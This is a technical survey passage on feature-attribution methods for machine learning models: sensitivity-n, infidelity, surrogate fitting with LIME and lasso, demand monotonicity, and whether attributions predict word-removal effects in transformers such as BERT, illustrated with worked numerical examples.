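Some attribution method satisfies sensitivity-n for every n, at every input, exactly when the model is additive. Ancona and colleagues conclude that the methods they study satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear, which is too strong. Their proof assumes that every nonlinear model has two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, but nonlinear additive models have no such pair. For example, for x₁ + x₂² at (3, 4), occlusion gives attributions of (3, 16), which correctly predict the effects of all three possible removals.

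Products are especially difficult because removing any one feature lowers the output to zero. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives the smallest total error that any attribution can have over all removals from a product, and conjectures that this error grows exponentially with the number of features.

Sensitivity-1 implies linearity, because each attribution is a difference between two outputs, and the difference for a sum of models is the sum of their differences. This supports linearity better than Hesse and colleagues did, since it derives the axiom from a requirement to predict. Completeness alone doesn't imply linearity. For example, Kumar and colleagues' method of equal shares, which divides the change in output equally among the features a model uses, is complete but not linear.

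Sensitivity-1 doesn't imply homogeneity, and for some models the two are incompatible. For B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1), removing x₁ lowers the output by 2 at (2, 1) and by 5 at (4, 2). A homogeneous attribution that correctly gave 2 at (2, 1) would give 4 at (4, 2), which is the wrong prediction.

Ancona and colleagues also measured how closely methods approach the requirement on trained networks. For each set size, they removed 100 random sets of features and correlated the changes in output with the sums of the removed features' attributions. Occlusion did best when they removed few features, and its correlation fell as the sets grew. Integrated Gradients better captured the joint effects of many features. On a shallow network that classified movie reviews, all the methods agreed and had nearly perfect correlations for most set sizes, which suggests that the network behaved almost linearly.

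### The average error over chosen changes

Correlation ignores scale, so attributions ten times too large would score just as well. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the squared error instead. They define the infidelity of an explanation a as

average of (I · a − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²,

where I is a random list of amounts to subtract from the features. The product I · a multiplies each amount by its feature's number in a and adds up the results, so it is the predicted drop in output. The numbers in a are effects per unit, like slopes, and have to be multiplied by a distance to give contributions.

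If we start again at (2, 1) and lower x₁ by either 1 or 2, with equal probability, the output of F drops by 2 or 3. The slope of 2 predicts drops of 2 and 4, so its infidelity is (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.5. The slope is exact for the smaller change, but the number with the lowest infidelity is 1.6, which predicts drops of 1.6 and 3.2 and has an infidelity of 0.1.

Infidelity can cover any changes to the input that its user chooses. If the changes are tiny and each affects a single feature, the best explanation is Gradient. If each change sets one feature to zero, the best explanation multiplied by the feature values is occlusion. A particular distribution over sets of features gives the Shapley value. For images, Yeh and colleagues remove squares instead of scattered pixels, since one can infer most of what a single missing pixel contained from the pixels around it.

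The best explanation has a formula:

a = (average of I Iᵀ)⁻¹ · (average of I · (F(x) − F(x − I))).

The first factor, a matrix, depends only on the changes, and the second is linear in the model. So minimizing infidelity yields a linear method as long as the matrix has an inverse. If the only change is a move to the baseline, the matrix has no inverse. Many explanations then have an infidelity of zero, and a method can choose among them nonlinearly.

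The explanation need not be homogeneous even when the model is homogeneous, as F is, because the changes to x₁ whose effects we want to predict stay the same size when the input is scaled. At (4, 2), lowering x₁ by 1 or 2 reduces the output of F by exactly 2 or 4, so the best number is 2, compared with 1.6 at (2, 1). Multiplying by the values of x₁ gives contributions of 3.2 at (2, 1) and 8 at (4, 2), but homogeneity would require the second to be 6.4.

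Infidelity also rules out the method that assigns zero to every feature, which satisfies both of the 2021 axioms. In the example at (2, 1), that method's infidelity is (2² + 3²)/2 = 6.5. Yeh and colleagues also measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, but a constant explanation gets a perfect score, so they use this measure only alongside infidelity.

### Fitting a simpler model

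Another way to explain a model near an input is to replace it with a simpler one, called a surrogate, that gives similar outputs there. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, define the explanation as the surrogate g, from some class of simple models, that minimizes

average of loss(F, g) over a chosen neighborhood of x.

They prove that eight common methods do this with a linear surrogate. The methods differ in the neighborhood and in whether the surrogate has to match the model's outputs or its slopes. For six of them:

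| Method | Neighborhood | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Points very close to the input | Slopes |
| Input×Gradient | Points on the line to zero, very close to the input | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole line from zero to the input | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Inputs that differ in one feature being on or off | Outputs |
| LIME | Random sets of features on or off, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
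| Kernel version of SHAP | Random sets of features on or off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

Integrated Gradients fits this description because the average of a set of slopes is the single number with the smallest squared distance from them.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighborhood, its largest error in some other neighborhood is at least d. For example, let F(x) = |x| for inputs between −1 and 1. The best linear model for the whole range is the constant ½, which is off by up to ½, so d = ½. The surrogate g(x) = x, which explains the model near x = 0.5, is exact for all positive inputs, but at x = −1 it gives −1 while the model outputs 1, an error of 2.

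The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of d, since every surrogate must be off by at least d somewhere. But in practice it means that nobody can call an explanation the best without naming the neighborhood. The theorem places no limit on models in the surrogate's class, since d is zero for them. Han and colleagues propose, as a basic check, that a method should be able to recover such a model exactly. Günther and colleagues conjecture more generally that local explanations can be useful at every input only if the model is already simple.

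A local fit predicts changes that stay within its neighborhood. Whether it implies linearity depends on how we do the fitting.

### Ridge, lasso and short explanations

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate that must match the model's behavior near the input and be simple enough for a person to understand. To meet the first requirement, LIME gives more weight to variations close to the original input when fitting the surrogate.

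*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes ridge regression as LIME's default way of fitting the surrogate. Ridge regression minimizes the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights. The solution is

w = (ZᵀΠZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀΠy.

Here Z lists the sampled variations, Π holds their weights, I is the identity matrix, and y lists the model's outputs. Only y depends on the model. If we use the same variations for two models and add the models, their lists y add, and so do their explanations. The method is therefore linear.

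The lasso penalizes the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, so it sets small weights to exactly zero. In an example with the models 0.6z and 0.8z, sampled at z = 1 and z = −1, ridge regression adds w² to the average squared error, and the lasso adds 2|w|.

| Model | Ridge weight | Lasso weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6z | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.8z | 0.4 | 0 |
| Their sum, 1.4z | 0.7 | 0.4 |

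Ridge and lasso both choose their weights by how well they predict the model's outputs, with a penalty, but only the ridge weights are additive.

Ribeiro and colleagues use the lasso to limit the length of the explanation, because nobody can take in hundreds of weights. They select a fixed number of features with the lasso and then fit those features' weights by ordinary least squares. Suppose that the limit is one feature, and that two features are independently −1 or 1 with equal probability:

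- For 3z₁ + 2z₂, the best explanation is (3, 0).
- For −2z₁ + z₂, it is (−2, 0).
- For their sum, z₁ + 3z₂, it is (0, 3).

Linearity would require (1, 0) for the sum, which has an average squared error of 9, while (0, 3) has an error of 1. No linear method can therefore give the best one-feature explanation for all three models. A nonlinear method can, so it predicts better than any linear method that keeps to the same length. This gives a counterexample for attributions, which the threshold rule could not provide. The limit on length isn't arbitrary, because the first premise of the 2021 argument is plausible only if a person can apply the explanation without running the model.

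Without feature selection, LIME can be linear in the model without being homogeneous in the input. For tables of numerical data, its default version divides each feature's range into four bins. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough samples, the explanation LIME fits by ordinary least squares is linear in the model and depends on the input only through which bins contain its values. Doubling an input may therefore leave the explanation unchanged, or change it completely if a value crosses into another bin.

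Linearity doesn't make LIME's surrogate accurate either. Garreau and von Luxburg find that some choices of neighborhood width reduce an important feature's weight to zero. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of a simplified version of LIME, concluded that LIME can miss important features and that its surrogate isn't faithful to the model.

### Attributions that rise with their features

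Demand monotonicity, which Sundararajan and Najmi take from the theory of cost sharing, applies when the model's output never falls as feature i rises. It requires that raising feature i alone not lower that feature's attribution.

Integrated Gradients violates this. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a zero baseline, it gives the attributions (1, 0). If x₁ rises to 4, the output rises from 1 to 3, but the attribution of x₁ falls from 1 to 0 and that of x₂ rises from 0 to 3. The Shapley value of x₁ instead rises from ½ to 1½.

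A violation can lead readers to the wrong conclusion about the model. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model 100x₁ + x₂ on data in which (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. One version of SHAP handles absent features by averaging the model's output over the data points that match the present features. It gives x₂ an attribution of about 16.1 at (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1). Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, but someone comparing these attributions might conclude that it lowers the output. The attribution falls because x₂ = 0 occurs in the data only with x₁ = 1.

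Demand monotonicity implies neither linearity nor homogeneity. If we cube every Shapley value, each attribution still rises and falls when the Shapley value does, so demand monotonicity still holds, but doubling the model's output multiplies the attributions by 8. Doubling both the input and the baseline of a homogeneous model does the same. Sundararajan and Najmi have to assume linearity separately when they use demand monotonicity to single out the Shapley value.

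This requirement also does little to make attributions predictable, since it limits only the direction in which an attribution changes. A method that assigns zero to every feature satisfies it. But if a method satisfies it and a feature's attribution falls when only that feature rises, a reader can correctly conclude that raising the feature sometimes lowers the output.

### Additive explanations of transformers

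Many attributions of text classifiers suggest that the effects of words add up. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that the output of a simplified transformer can't be a sum of the effects of individual words, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

Suppose an additive model adds 1.5 to a review's score for each "perfect", so two add 3 and three add 4.5. A transformer gives the same output for one, two or three copies, because its attention layers compute weighted averages over the words, with weights that sum to 1, and the average of identical items is the same item. The same argument applies to multiple layers.

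The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the numbers that encode each word's position in a transformer's input. With them, a transformer could in theory distinguish one copy of a word from two. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't undo the averaging for every possible text. They also trained standard BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models, with positional embeddings, on artificial data in which the correct output was the sum of the words' effects. The models' outputs hardly changed as "perfect" was repeated, while small ReLU networks came close to the correct sums.

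As an alternative surrogate, they propose SLALOM, which gives each word t a value v(t) and an importance s(t):

F = Σ αᵢ · v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ)).

For example, let "perfect" have the value 2 and exp(s) = 3, and let "the" have the value 0 and exp(s) = 1. The output is then (3 · 2 + 1 · 0)/4 = 1.5. Removing "the" raises the output to 2, even though its value is 0, because "perfect" then gets all the weight.

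The proof rules out only exact agreement on all texts, so an additive surrogate could still predict small edits to one text well. Leemann and colleagues also tested such edits. When they removed up to ten words and predicted the change in output, SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method. On a deletion test that used only the ranking of the words, SLALOM did about as well as SHAP, so its advantage was in predicting the size of the changes.

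SLALOM, the most predictive explanation in this comparison, isn't linear in the model. If a model's outputs double, the values double but the importances stay the same. However, SLALOM gives each word two numbers, so it isn't an attribution in the usual sense. Homogeneity has no clear meaning here, because a word can't be multiplied by a number.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether attributions match the effect of removing one word at a time, as sensitivity-1 requires. It mainly studies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output backward through the layers until it reaches the inputs. One version, AttnLRP, divides it between the attention weights and the content they act on. Another, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, as Golden's frozen model does.

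The table gives the correlations with the removal effects in BERT, on sentences from movie reviews (SST) and on whole reviews (IMDB):

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Integrated Gradients is linear and complete, yet its attributions did not help predict the effects of these removals. You et al. also prove that AttnLRP's attributions can depend on how a network calculates its output. For x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), multiplying the first two features first gives attributions of (6, 6, 12), while multiplying the last two first gives (12, 6, 6). Removing any one feature lowers the output by 24 in both cases. The study covers only BERT and a small attention network, and masking words may produce texts unlike those in the training data.

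### The case for axioms

The same study illustrates why someone might distrust such tests. In it, You and colleagues also removed words cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the resulting outputs. A larger gap means a better ranking. On IMDB, CP-LRP scored 6.75, while the exact effects of removing single words, which are a perfect explanation by the other test, scored only 3.14.

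The same explanation can predict well or badly on the same altered inputs, depending on whether the reader starts from the baseline or the full input. Suppose a model multiplies ten features that all equal 1, the baseline is zero, and the explanation assigns zero to every feature. A reader who starts from the baseline and adds features will always predict 0, which is right for 1,023 of the 1,024 possible sets, since the product is zero until all ten features are present. *Sum-of-Parts* uses this explanation to prove that products allow very small insertion errors. But a reader who starts from the full input and removes features will always predict 1, which is wrong for all 1,023 sets that remove anything.

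Sarpong and Commey point out that a proof that a method satisfies the completeness axiom holds regardless of which data or network a benchmark uses. A test on 100 random removals gives little evidence about other removals, whereas a proof of linearity covers every model and input for which the method is defined. This helps developers who don't yet know what questions people will ask about a model.

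The axioms guarantee a relation between attributions at every input, but that relation may not help anyone predict the model. Methods that satisfy the axioms also depend on choices about which changes matter. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline and a path, and in Han and colleagues' framework the path is the method's neighborhood. A proof of linearity can't replace checking whether attributions predict the effect of deleting a word, as the near-zero correlations for Integrated Gradients in BERT show.
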